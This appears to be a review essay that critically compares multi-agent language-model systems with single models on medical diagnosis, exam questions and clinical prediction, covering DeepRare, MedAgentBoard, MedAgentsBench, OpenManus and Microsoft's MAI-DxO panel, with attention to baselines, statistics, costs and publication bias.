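The best-known multi-agent system for rare diseases is DeepRare, which runs on DeepSeek-V3. According to *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*, a central agent breaks up the task, chooses which other agents to call and combines their evidence, and the system has more than 40 specialised tools. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports that DeepRare's first answer was right in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for physicians.

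LabMedica also reports that ten specialists agreed with the system's reasoning 95.4% of the time. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the specialists were checking only the accuracy of DeepRare's references, in a sample of 180 cases. The figure doesn't show how often the diagnoses were right, because a system can cite its sources accurately and still reach a wrong diagnosis.

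The comparison with physicians doesn't show whether DeepRare needs multiple agents, because that would require comparing it with a single agent on DeepSeek-V3 that has the same tools and access to past cases. Nguyen and colleagues report that on LIRICAL, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 39.5% of cases without its database of 67,795 solved cases, and in 51.6% to 56.0% with it. Even with many agents and tools, DeepRare gained at least 12 percentage points from examples, and a field with little data has no such database.

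liteOdyssey scored 58.6% on the same cases with one agent and no case bank. (This is slightly higher than the 55.9% in the table because the comparison used a more lenient way of matching disease names.) It would be wrong to conclude that one agent beats a team, because liteOdyssey ran on GPT-5.4, a much newer model than DeepSeek-V3. What the result does establish is that a case bank isn't the only route to a score in this range.

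In one comparison using the same model, teams of agents scored about the same as a single agent. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, tested GPT-5.1 without tools on 302 rare-disease cases, giving half marks for a diagnosis in the right family. A single agent that answered directly scored 48.5%. A hierarchy in which a "resident" listed three diagnoses and two seniors narrowed them down scored 50.0%, and a panel of three specialists with a chairman scored 49.8%. These differences are well within the margin of error of about five points. The single agent's score is also close to Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold, around which their rule predicts little difference.

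Almasoud's fourth design, a debate, scored only 27.3%. A critic had to attack every proposed diagnosis, however strong, so the judge often abandoned correct answers. The damage was greatest in categories that the single agent handled well, such as allergic disease.

In *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that an older team of four doctor agents and a supervisor, all running on GPT-4, beat single models on the same 302 cases. Perhaps GPT-5.1 alone already provides the benefit that conversation between agents added to GPT-4, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different team designs.

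### Agents that tune their own prompts

If a developer has no examples for each role and no expert to write a procedure, the agents might write their own instructions. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital built such a system. One agent classifies clinical notes, a second reviews the cases it missed, and a third reviews its false alarms. Two more agents turn these criticisms into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats.

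The first application was finding signs of cognitive decline in clinical notes. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.93 on the notes used for refinement, against 0.87 for expert-tuned prompts. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run inside a hospital. The system found 91% of positive cases when positive and negative notes were balanced, but only 62% when positives were as rare as they are in practice. An independent expert judged the system's reasoning appropriate in 44% of the missed cases, so some of them may have been labelling errors.

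Rarer symptoms caused more serious problems. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) ran the system on Llama 3.1 70B with 400 notes, half for tuning and half for validation. The system started with only a symptom's name and had seven rounds to improve. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of notes, chest pain in 12%, and brain fog (the poor memory and concentration that can follow Covid) in 3%.

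Further tuning made all three classifiers worse. Between the first and last rounds, F1 on the validation notes fell from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain and from 0.25 to 0.09 for brain fog. The share of brain-fog cases the system found swung between 0% and 100%. When it found none, its accuracy was still 95% or higher, because almost every note was negative.

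The small number of positive notes explains much of this. Three per cent of 200 notes is six, so missing one lowers sensitivity by about 17 percentage points. An agent that rewrites a prompt because of two missed cases may be reacting to two oddly worded notes. The rewritten prompt then produces false alarms, and the next revision suppresses them but misses the true cases again.

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that monitored the scores and told the system to change direction when they stopped improving. For brain fog, this produced the highest F1 on the tuning notes, 0.47, but an F1 of zero on the validation notes. The second, a selector agent, did better. It let all seven rounds finish and then chose the prompt with the best score on the tuning notes, an approach recommended in the hospital's own account, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents*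 (2026).

The selector prevented the collapse, but it chose the first round for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds contributed nothing to the final classifiers. On brain fog, the second round would have scored 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the first. The selector also depends on the same few labels that misled the tuning. If it could also have chosen from the guiding agent's prompts, its rule would have favoured the one that found no cases in the validation notes.

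The paper's main comparison is with word lists compiled by experts. The selected prompt's F1 for brain fog was 331% higher than the word list's, but the list flagged every note, which made it useless as a classifier. The prompt scored slightly higher than the list for chest pain (0.72 against 0.67) and slightly lower for shortness of breath (0.75 against 0.79). Matching an expert's list from a two-word prompt is useful, though the result is due mostly to the model and the first round.

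This system and liteOdyssey both used errors to improve their instructions and a model as a critic. In liteOdyssey, a clinician could reject a change that happened to fit the development cases but made no medical sense. The self-tuning agents could judge changes only by the labels, about six of which were positive for brain fog.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would test a single agent and a team of agents with 0, 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations. Both would use the same model, tools and total number of tokens. The experiment would repeat each condition with several random choices of demonstrations, since a lucky choice of four could affect the results more than the architecture does.

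Researchers comparing a team with a single agent would also have to decide what counts as the same amount of data. Sixteen final answers give a single agent sixteen demonstrations, but a four-role team may need 64 annotations to have sixteen for each role. One fair solution is to give both sides the same number of hours of an expert's time. The comparison should also include a single agent that receives the team's written instructions, to separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of dividing the work. The reflection and essay studies did not include this test.

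If specialised roles make up for missing examples, the multi-agent team should clearly outperform the single agent when neither is given examples, and its lead should shrink as examples are added. Li and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern, but the team's lead without examples was too small to mean much. Idowu and Almasoud found almost the same gap with and without examples, which suggests that their team's small advantage was unrelated to the lack of examples.

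The test would need many cases. Detecting a difference between 80% and 85% accuracy, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, takes about 900 cases per system if the systems get different cases. If both systems answer the same cases and exactly one is right on 15% of them, about 470 cases are enough. Showing that the team's lead changes takes more cases because it means comparing two differences in accuracy. With separate cases for each condition, detecting a five-point change in the lead would take about 1,800 cases per condition.

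No field with a real shortage has that many examples, so researchers would have to simulate a shortage by hiding most of the labels in a large collection. The essays that Idowu and Almasoud used come from a set of 24,278, which is more than enough. However, a current model has probably been trained on a great deal of text about marking school essays. A better test would use a new marking scheme, or a hospital's unpublished rules for referring patients, so that the model has to learn the standard from the demonstrations or from what the agents can look up.

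## Do teams answer medical questions better than one model?

Medical exam questions come in large banks with known answers, so they are convenient for testing teams of agents. On most of these tests, teams beat a single model that answers straight away. Most of that lead disappears when the single model reasons step by step or answers several times, so the size of the lead depends as much on the baseline as on the team's design.

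### Four kinds of medical task

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compares teams of agents with single language models and with conventional models, which are smaller and trained for one task. It covers four kinds of task: answering questions about text or images, summarising research in plain language, predicting outcomes from hospital records, and analysing clinical data. Most of the tests used DeepSeek-V3, with Qwen-VL-Max for the images. The question-answering teams were MedAgents, MDAgents, ReConcile (in which different models discuss their answers) and ColaCare (which imitates a meeting of specialists).

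The table gives the best score in each group on the first three kinds of task. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. AUROC is the percentage chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Task | Measure | Trained model | Single language model | Team |
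|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing questions (MedQA) | % correct | 36.6 | 89.9 | 85.3 |
| Research abstracts, yes/no/maybe (PubMedQA) | % correct | 70.4 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Research abstracts, free text (PubMedQA) | Judge's score | – | 91.2 | 81.7 |
| Pathology images, yes/no (PathVQA) | % correct | 91.4 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| Radiology images, yes/no (VQA-RAD) | % correct | 89.1 | 69.6 | 77.1 |
| Radiology images, free text (VQA-RAD) | % correct | 72.0 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
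| Plain-language summaries (Cochrane) | ROUGE-L | 42.2 | 35.6 | 34.3 |
| Death in hospital (MIMIC-IV) | AUROC | 94.3 | 86.0 | 82.9 |
| Readmission within 30 days (MIMIC-IV) | AUROC | 82.5 | 73.9 | 68.9 |
| Death from Covid (Tongji Hospital) | AUROC | 99.0 | 95.7 | 93.6 |

On MedQA, whether the best team outscored a single model depended on how the single model was used. The best team, MedAgents, scored 85.3%, compared with 77.5% for DeepSeek-V3 answering directly. But DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.3% when told to work step by step, and 89.9% with a vote over several such answers, typically five. MedAgents needed about 20 model calls per question in an earlier comparison. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of four to five points, so MedAgents may not be worse than the vote, but there is no sign that it is better.

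On free-text questions about research abstracts, the simplest method, a single model answering directly, scored highest at 91.2. A language model marked the answers and was told to penalise wordiness and any detail that was not in the reference answer. Step-by-step prompting lowered the single model's score to 83.6, close to the best team's 81.7, so the teams probably lost marks for long answers rather than for working together.

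For the summaries, Zhu and colleagues built a pipeline of seven agents, including a metaphor analyst, a terminology interpreter and a proofreader. On all five collections of texts, a single model with the best of three prompts scored higher than the pipeline on both ROUGE-L and a measure of simplification. The best prompt usually included two sample summaries. As with the student reflections and essays, a few examples helped more than extra agents. The trained models did better still on ROUGE-L, but summaries score higher on that measure when they copy the style of the reference summaries, which these models had been trained to do.

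### Why models trained on records are hard to beat

The best trained models outperformed both single language models and teams on images and hospital records. A language model learns from text that certain test results are dangerous. A model trained on records of which patients with those results died can also learn how much weight to give each result and how to interpret a trend over several days. AdaCare, the trained model that predicted deaths best, learned from 8,750 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records from Boston. The language models received the test results as text, with units and normal ranges but no example cases with known outcomes.

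Trained models can also do well with little data. AdaCare scored 99.0 on the records of Covid patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan after training on only 140 patients. XGBoost, a standard method for tables of numbers, scored 98.1 using only each patient's last set of results. Deaths may be unusually easy to predict here, since the last results before a death tend to be very abnormal. Still, a hospital with 140 labelled records should try a conventional model before it builds a team of agents.

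Trained models did not always do well. When predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, XGBoost scored 64.6, below DeepSeek-V3's 76.9, because a single set of results gave it too little information. The trained text models also did badly on MedQA, where BioLinkBERT scored 32.5% after training on about 10,000 questions.

Teams sometimes scored higher than their backbone model did alone. ColaCare raised DeepSeek-V3's score for predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV from 76.9 to 82.9, but GPT-4o scored 86.0 without a team. All these scores are imprecise because the test set included only 17 deaths. DeepSeek-V3 alone made just one prediction per patient, and averaging several might have closed part of the gap with ColaCare.

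The teams' clearest success was in data analysis. The multi-agent system OpenManus got 5 of 12 tasks right when building predictive models from the Tongji data, and a single model got 1. On MIMIC-IV, the single model got none of 13 right, in seven cases because it didn't save the predictive model it had built. The agent systems could run their code and respond to errors, while the single model only wrote code. This difference matters less for simple data extraction, and there the single model and the best agent system each got 10 of 12 MIMIC-IV tasks right. The teams' advantage may therefore come from running code, which a single agent could also do.

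### Questions that most models get wrong

When models score 90% on exam questions, a team has little room to improve. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, dealt with this by collecting questions that most models got wrong. The group is at Yale and includes the developers of MedAgents. Its benchmark first appeared in March 2025 as MedAgentsBench, and the journal *Patterns* published a revised version in July 2026 under the longer name. Both names refer to the same set of 862 hard questions. (MedAgentBench, without the "s", is a different test that uses simulated patient records.)

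Shao and colleagues ran ten models on eight collections of medical questions and kept the questions that fewer than half of the models answered correctly. They took at most 100 from each collection, except for one that they split in two, where they took up to 100 from each half. Medical students then removed 21 questions for wrong answer keys, missing information or irrelevance, and graded a sample for how many steps of reasoning each question needed. The grading was not always reliable. One published example reaches the right option by wrongly attributing the anthrax bacterium's capsule to the pneumococcus.

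This selection makes single models look worse than they are. GPT-4o answered 88.2% of the full MedQA set correctly but only 32.2% of the hard questions, because those questions were chosen partly on the basis of its own errors. Random guessing would score about 20% on the whole benchmark, judging by the number of options per question, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 11.0% when it answered directly. On such questions, any method that gets a model to change its answers will tend to raise its score, even if the method adds no medical insight. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "hard" depends on the models they tested.

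A fairer baseline is the same model prompted to reason step by step. The table gives average accuracy across the benchmark. MultiPersona is a single-agent method because one model writes the views of several characters within a single context.

| Backbone model | Step by step | MultiPersona | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
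| o1-mini | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| o3-mini | 33.0 | 34.5 | 32.4 | 35.2 |

MedAgents scored lower than step-by-step prompting with all four models, and MDAgents scored lower with three. With the fourth, o3-mini, MDAgents had the highest score in the study. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that teams and reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) complement each other, and ICT Health's *Benchmark compares new AI reasoning for clinical decisions* (2026) repeats the conclusion. They measure the seven-point gain from the 27.8% that o3-mini scored when answering directly, but about five of those points came from the step-by-step prompt. MDAgents scored 2.2 points higher than that prompt and 0.7 higher than MultiPersona, and each score has a margin of error of about three points.

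The study may also understate what teams can do. Shao and colleagues limited the agent methods to two rounds of inference, and MDAgents to three agents, whereas MedAgents originally allowed up to five rounds of revision. They also tested AFlow, which automatically searches for a good sequence of model calls. It scored 29.8% with GPT-4o, the best result for that model and about two points above MultiPersona.

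The cost figures are more decisive. GPT-4o with agent methods scored 25% to 30% and cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as o3-mini answering directly, which scored 27.8%. Switching to a better model therefore gave about the same accuracy as adding agents, for far less money. The comparison leaves out the cost of training o3-mini, but a hospital that pays per question doesn't bear that cost directly. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company may find it harder to switch.

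Two of the cases Shao and colleagues analysed show how a mixture of views can help or hurt. One patient had a bone infection after a cat bite, which points to a particular bacterium and antibiotic. All the MultiPersona characters focused on a different, drug-resistant bacterium, and their agreement reinforced the mistake. A model that repeatedly criticised its own draft found the right antibiotic. The other patient had septic shock, and the characters disagreed about which drug to give next. They compared their reasons with the treatment guidelines and corrected a mistake that came from following a single line of reasoning.

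In *Inter-Agent Information Sharing in Multi-Agent Medical Diagnosis*, Shao, Shao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Yale team, ran a controlled experiment to test whether agents diagnose better when they share information. Sharing changed some intermediate results and the number of tokens used, but it gave no statistically supported gain in the final diagnoses.

### OpenManus and Manus

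*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose agent systems on medical problems. OpenManus is open source and ran on Meta's Llama-4. Manus is a commercial product with a planner, an executor and a verifier. Both could browse the web, run code and edit files. The table compares the best version of OpenManus on each test with Llama-4 alone. In the two AgentClinic tests, the system had to question a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis.

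| Test | Llama-4 accuracy | OpenManus accuracy | Llama-4 tokens | OpenManus tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, MedQA cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 14,576 | 168,957 |
| AgentClinic, MIMIC-IV cases | 21.0% | 28.0% | 14,885 | 184,227 |
| MedAgentsBench, hard questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 276 | 29,150 |

Neither the nine-point gain on the MedQA cases nor the gain on the MIMIC-IV cases was statistically significant. With about 214 MedQA cases, chance could produce a nine-point gap. The original OpenManus scored 48.1% on the MedQA cases, slightly below Llama-4, despite using six times as many tokens. Telling it to act as a physician's assistant raised its score to 56.5%, and encouraging it to use its tools raised it to 60.3%, so most of the improvement over the original version came from better instructions.

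On MedAgentsBench, OpenManus did significantly better than Llama-4 but not significantly better than GPT-4.1, which scored 28.8% on its own. GPT-4.1 used 274 tokens per question, and OpenManus used about 100 times as many tokens as either model. OpenManus took 20 seconds per question, while Llama-4 took less than a tenth of a second.

Llama-4 seems to have done very little reasoning, since the questions alone average 147 of its 276 tokens. In the Yale study, a step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions from about 18% to 26%, a larger gain than OpenManus's seven points over Llama-4. Llama-4 might have caught up with OpenManus given the same prompt and a few hundred more tokens, but Liu and colleagues did not report such a test.

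The other results were no more encouraging. Manus scored 16.1% on MedAgentsBench, below every other system except MedGemma, which scored about the same. On biology and medicine questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, OpenManus scored 8.6% and Llama-4 scored 5.0%, but the difference was again not significant. On that exam's image questions, a version of OpenManus with a tool for reading medical images scored 15.5% and Llama-4 scored 10.3%, but the gap appears to be only three questions.

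These tests provide little evidence about specialised roles. OpenManus differs from Llama-4 alone in its tools, instructions, number of steps and token use, so any of these could explain a gain. Its tools are also general, unlike the drug database in the porphyria example. With web access, it may have found some of the exam questions online. To isolate the effect of roles, Liu and colleagues would have needed to compare OpenManus with a single Llama-4 agent that had the same tools and could take as many steps.

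Liu and colleagues also report that the agent systems' safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), although hallucinations remained common. This doesn't show that the final answers contained fewer hallucinations than a single model's would, because a system that writes 100 times as much text can produce many more of them before filtering.

### Pooled results and publication bias

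Papers that introduce agent systems give a much more favourable picture than independent benchmarks, which find many ties and losses. *MDIA* (2026) cites a systematic review of 20 studies of medical agents, in which every agent system beat its baseline model. One likely reason for this perfect record is publication bias, because developers whose agent team fails to beat a single model will often change the team or drop the project without publishing the failure. Another likely reason is weak baselines. The largest gain that *MDIA* quotes from the review, a median improvement of 53 percentage points, was for single agents with tools, so it is not evidence for teams.

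Reviews can select results a second time. Spieser and colleagues favour studies in which teams did well, and they highlight a rise in the accuracy of cancer treatment decisions from 30.3% to 87.2%. Such a large rise suggests that the agents had information or tools the baseline lacked.

How MedAgents and MDAgents compare can depend heavily on who runs the test. In the paper that introduced MDAgents, MDAgents beat MedAgents on MedQA by almost ten points, using GPT-4 and 50 questions. When Zhu and colleagues ran both on DeepSeek-V3 with 200 questions, MedAgents won by more than six points. The different models and small samples could explain the reversal, but developers also tend to put more effort into their own systems than into their competitors'. Independent testers, meanwhile, may set up a team less well than its developers would.

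Pooling many small studies can give a more reliable answer. In *The Application Landscape Analysis of Multi-agent Collaboration Research in the Medical Field*, a 2026 preprint from a different group, Zhu, Li and colleagues searched more than 127,000 records and pooled eight comparisons of teams with single models. Most of their wider review concerns other uses, such as diagnosis and research, but the pooled studies mainly tested medical question answering, from neurology board exams to the Spanish-language medical licensing exam.

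The preprint's own quality ratings are a reason for caution. Of the eight studies, five used the same base model and settings for the team and the single model, five gave both the same tools, and four gave both the same token budget. Only two did all three, and even in those two, an equal budget may mean an equal limit per call. One of them tested MedAgents and MDAgents, which make many calls per question, so the teams could still have used far more tokens in total.

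None of the eight studies reported whether the researchers had tuned their prompts on the test questions. If a developer adjusts a team's prompts until its test score rises but leaves the single model's prompt alone, the team will show a gain that doesn't carry over to new questions. Only one study stated that its questions were absent from the models' training data, and only three reported results over several runs.

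The studies also differ too much for an average to mean much. Their models range from GPT-3.5 to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. In two studies each agent contributed once, and in six the agents revised their work over several rounds. An average would hide how widely the effect varies, which a developer choosing a team of agents for one hospital needs to know.

Statistics can't fully correct for unpublished failures either. The usual test for publication bias checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and it is unreliable with fewer than about ten studies. Zhu, Li and colleagues also repeated their analysis, leaving out each of the eight studies in turn. This can show whether the result depends on one unusual study, but not whether all eight share a weakness or whether unfavourable studies went unpublished.

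### A newer model and more realistic questions

Most of these tests use exam questions and models from 2024 or 2025. *MDIA* describes a more recent team of agents, which uses 14 tools to answer questions from HealthBench Professional. OpenAI built this benchmark by selecting 525 tasks from about 15,000 conversations between clinicians and AI models. The tasks include medical documentation, research and advice on patient care, and the conversations cover 26 specialties. Doctors wrote the marking criteria, and an answer can earn partial credit.

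GPT-5.4, a newer model, has a reference score of 0.481 as a single agent on all 525 tasks, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. MDIA's developers set out to match or beat OpenAI's leading model without further training, a useful target for a small team with one engineer. But this compares a whole system, including its tools, with a model's reference score, so, as with OpenManus, it can't show whether dividing the work among agents helps.

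### Where a gain might survive

None of the tests on text questions shows a clear gain over a strong single-model baseline. On the hard PubMedQA questions in the Yale benchmark, which are about research abstracts, MDAgents beat step-by-step prompting with all four models, by 3 to 9 points. But it never scored more than 21%, and random guessing would score 33% because the questions have three possible answers. MDAgents may simply have changed more of the wrong answers. SPO, which uses a model to improve a single prompt, scored 31.3% with GPT-4o, against 20.7% for MDAgents.

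Teams seem more likely to help with yes-or-no questions about radiology images. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, MedAgents scored 77.1% on these, while the best single-model method, a vote over several step-by-step answers, scored 69.6%. The difference, about 15 questions out of 200, is just within the margin of error. Describing and discussing an image several times may bring out details that one reading misses. However, the lead shrank to about one point on pathology images, and the best team was slightly behind on radiology questions that needed a free-text answer.

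Even if the radiology gain is real, it matters only where nobody can train a model for the task. M³AE, a model trained on about 1,800 radiology questions, scored 89.1% on the yes-or-no questions where the gain appeared. A clinic with only a few dozen labelled images probably couldn't train such a model, so it would have some reason to test a team against a vote on its own images.

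## Do teams diagnose and handle clinical workloads better?

Exam questions give a model all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. A panel of roles might help with these decisions, for example by keeping a model from settling on its first guess. Microsoft tested this with the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in a June 2025 preprint, then with a newer model and more cases in an October 2026 paper in *Science*. The panel was slightly more accurate than the same model working alone, and the tests it ordered cost much less.

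### How Microsoft's diagnostic panel works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Each begins with a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and who has not improved with antibiotics. At each turn, the system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

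A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and reveals only what the system asks for. It gives the result of a named test but refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the file. In early trials it replied that such results were unavailable, which hinted that the system was pursuing the wrong line of investigation.

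One model plays all five roles on the panel:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- **Dr. Stewardship** argues for cheaper tests where they are as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
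- **Dr. Checklist** makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After discussing the case, the panel chooses whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. In the budgeted version, another model call estimates the price of each proposed test and the total spent so far, and the panel can then cancel tests. Test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list, and each round of questions counts as a $300 doctor's visit. When the panel gives a diagnosis, a judge model scores it against the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would be largely the same.

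The panel may not be a multi-agent system in the sense of having agents with separate contexts. Nori and colleagues published a transcript in which one message contains remarks from several roles. If a single model call generates all of them, the panel is one agent with an elaborate prompt, much like MultiPersona, the single-agent method in the Yale tests on hard exam questions. Its results would then be better evidence for using a structured procedure than for using a team.

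### Scurvy and hand sanitiser

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the *Science* paper, retells one of its cases. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums, and teeth that loosened and fell out. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague mixture of causes. The panel connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass surgery and the fact that they rarely ate fruit. It suspected scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C, and a blood test confirmed it.

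Dr. Challenger's job is to point out symptoms that a diagnosis doesn't explain, such as bleeding gums when the proposed cause of weak legs is a nerve disorder. Nori and colleagues describe a similar case with o3, an older OpenAI model. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of investigation. In its first round, the panel considered poisons available inside the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a toxicology test supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

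Researchers choose examples like these to illustrate a success, so the examples don't show how often the roles help. Nori and colleagues also reviewed a range of cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, and they credit Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with getting the panel to change course. But the preprint has no ablation that removes the roles one at a time, so it can't show whether Dr. Challenger was necessary, or whether o3 would have done as well with one extra instruction to list three diagnoses and look for evidence against the first.

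### The panel against the same model alone

The table gives the results on all 304 journal cases. The o3 figures come from the preprint. The GPT-5 figures come from 字母榜's account of the *Science* paper and from a Russian news report about it, *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026).

| System | Model | Correct | Cost of investigation per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
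| Panel, no budget | o3 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel, budgeted | o3 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels combined | o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Single model | GPT-5 | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Panel, no budget | GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| Panel, budgeted | GPT-5 | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Panel, tighter budget | GPT-5 | 79.6% | $1,303 |

With GPT-5, the panel without a budget got about 13 more cases right than the single model. Both systems worked on the same cases, so this gap is best judged with a paired test, which compares them case by case. Nori and colleagues ran one for each model in the preprint. With o3, the panel's lead of about 10 cases was not statistically significant, even in a one-sided test for improvement. The GPT-5 lead would be significant in an ordinary two-sided test only if exactly one system was right on fewer than about 40 of the 304 cases. If the systems' mistakes were unrelated, there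 would be about 94 such cases. The systems share a model and probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true number should be lower, but it could easily be above 40.

Weaker models gained more from the panel. Across the models in the preprint, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, and the gain was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. This fits Kim and colleagues' idea that coordination helps a strong single agent less. The gain did not shrink further between o3 and GPT-5, but the two models were almost equally accurate on their own.

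Combining several panels produced a significant gain with o3, from 78.6% to 85.5%. The panels work through the case independently, and a final panel chooses among their diagnoses. The preprint doesn't report the same procedure with several runs of o3 alone. On exam questions, repeated answers from a single model often matched or beat a team, so the extra runs may explain much of the gain.

The evidence on cost is stronger. The panel without a budget cut the cost of investigation by about 40% with o3, a highly significant reduction, and by about 35% with GPT-5. With the tightest budget, the GPT-5 panel was about as accurate as GPT-5 alone for less than a sixth of the cost. Computing costs hardly matter in this setting, because Nori and colleagues put them at about $0.15 a case, far less than the tests cost.

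It is less clear that the roles produced the saving. The preprint's prompt instructed single models to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but did not mention price. The panel had a role devoted to cost and could order at most three tests per round. A fairer comparison would give a single model the same prices, limits and instruction to be economical.

One of Microsoft's side experiments suggests that simple rules can save a lot of money. On the 56 most recent cases, Nori and colleagues compared a panel that could order several tests at once with one that had to take one step at a time. Both were right 83.9% of the time, but the one-step panel spent $3,991 per case, compared with $5,084 for the other. The panels had the same roles, so waiting for each result before choosing the next test saved about a fifth.

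Other researchers may be able to run the missing comparison. Blanco (2026) reports in *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* that Microsoft will release part of the benchmark, including the gatekeeper, the judge and the code that estimates costs. Blanco also reports that the panel did at least as well when Microsoft replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.5.

### The doctors' scores

On the journal cases, the panel was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, the finding Reuters led with in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Most of the difference, however, comes from the underlying model. Physicians with access to reference works and the internet scored 36.1%, GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% and the panel scored 83.2%, so the model accounts for about 43 of the 47 points between the physicians and the panel.

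The size of the gap also depends on whether the physicians could use references. In the preprint, 21 doctors from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through cases from the set of 56 without references. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which announced that study, described MAI-DxO as more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In the *Science* study, physicians without references scored 22.3%. Those with references scored about 14 points higher, which reduced the ratio of MAI-DxO's accuracy to theirs to 2.3.

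The journal publishes these cases because they are hard, and hospitals often need several specialists to solve them. The doctors in both studies were generalists who worked alone. A group of specialists discussing the case would be the natural human comparison for a panel, but Antipov notes that Microsoft did not test such a group.

The *Science* paper added 325 emergency department cases, which were more typical of everyday medicine. The panel diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and the physicians 46.8%, so the ratio of their accuracies fell again, to 1.7.

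Only the panels with a budget cost less than the physicians. Physicians with references spent an average of $4,725 per journal case, about $700 less than the GPT-5 panel without a budget. The *Science* paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft and own shares in the company, according to Antipov.

### What the simulation leaves out

Every journal case involves a real illness, so the test can't measure how often the panel would diagnose a healthy person with a disease, which matters for a system that looks for rare explanations. The panel also never has to examine a patient, interpret a scan itself or deal with a patient who forgets much of their history.

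Some of the evidence is also invented. In one published transcript, a 63-year-old woman has breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her kidneys and major blood vessels. The panel orders a biopsy to test for Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues. The result fits the disease almost perfectly, but the transcript marks it as synthetic, which means that the gatekeeper, a model with access to the diagnosis, wrote it. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Even so, an invented biopsy may be clearer than a real one, which can miss the diseased tissue or come back inconclusive. Clearer results would help the single model as well as the panel, so they would affect the comparison with real practice more than the comparison between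 the two designs.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a heart attack is far worse than missing a pulled muscle. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, EDBench-CP, that reports a rate of dangerous misses alongside accuracy and cost. It uses records of real emergency patients with chest pain and assigns each test a fixed price.

Models can also reach the correct diagnosis without completing the assessment. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinical tasks and checked whether they asked the essential questions, used the required tools and reached the right diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but met every requirement in only 29.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 87.4% and 24.3%. These single-model results suggest that current models have more room to improve in completing an assessment than in diagnosing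 the disease. A role like Dr. Checklist might help, though a checklist in a single agent's prompt might do the same.

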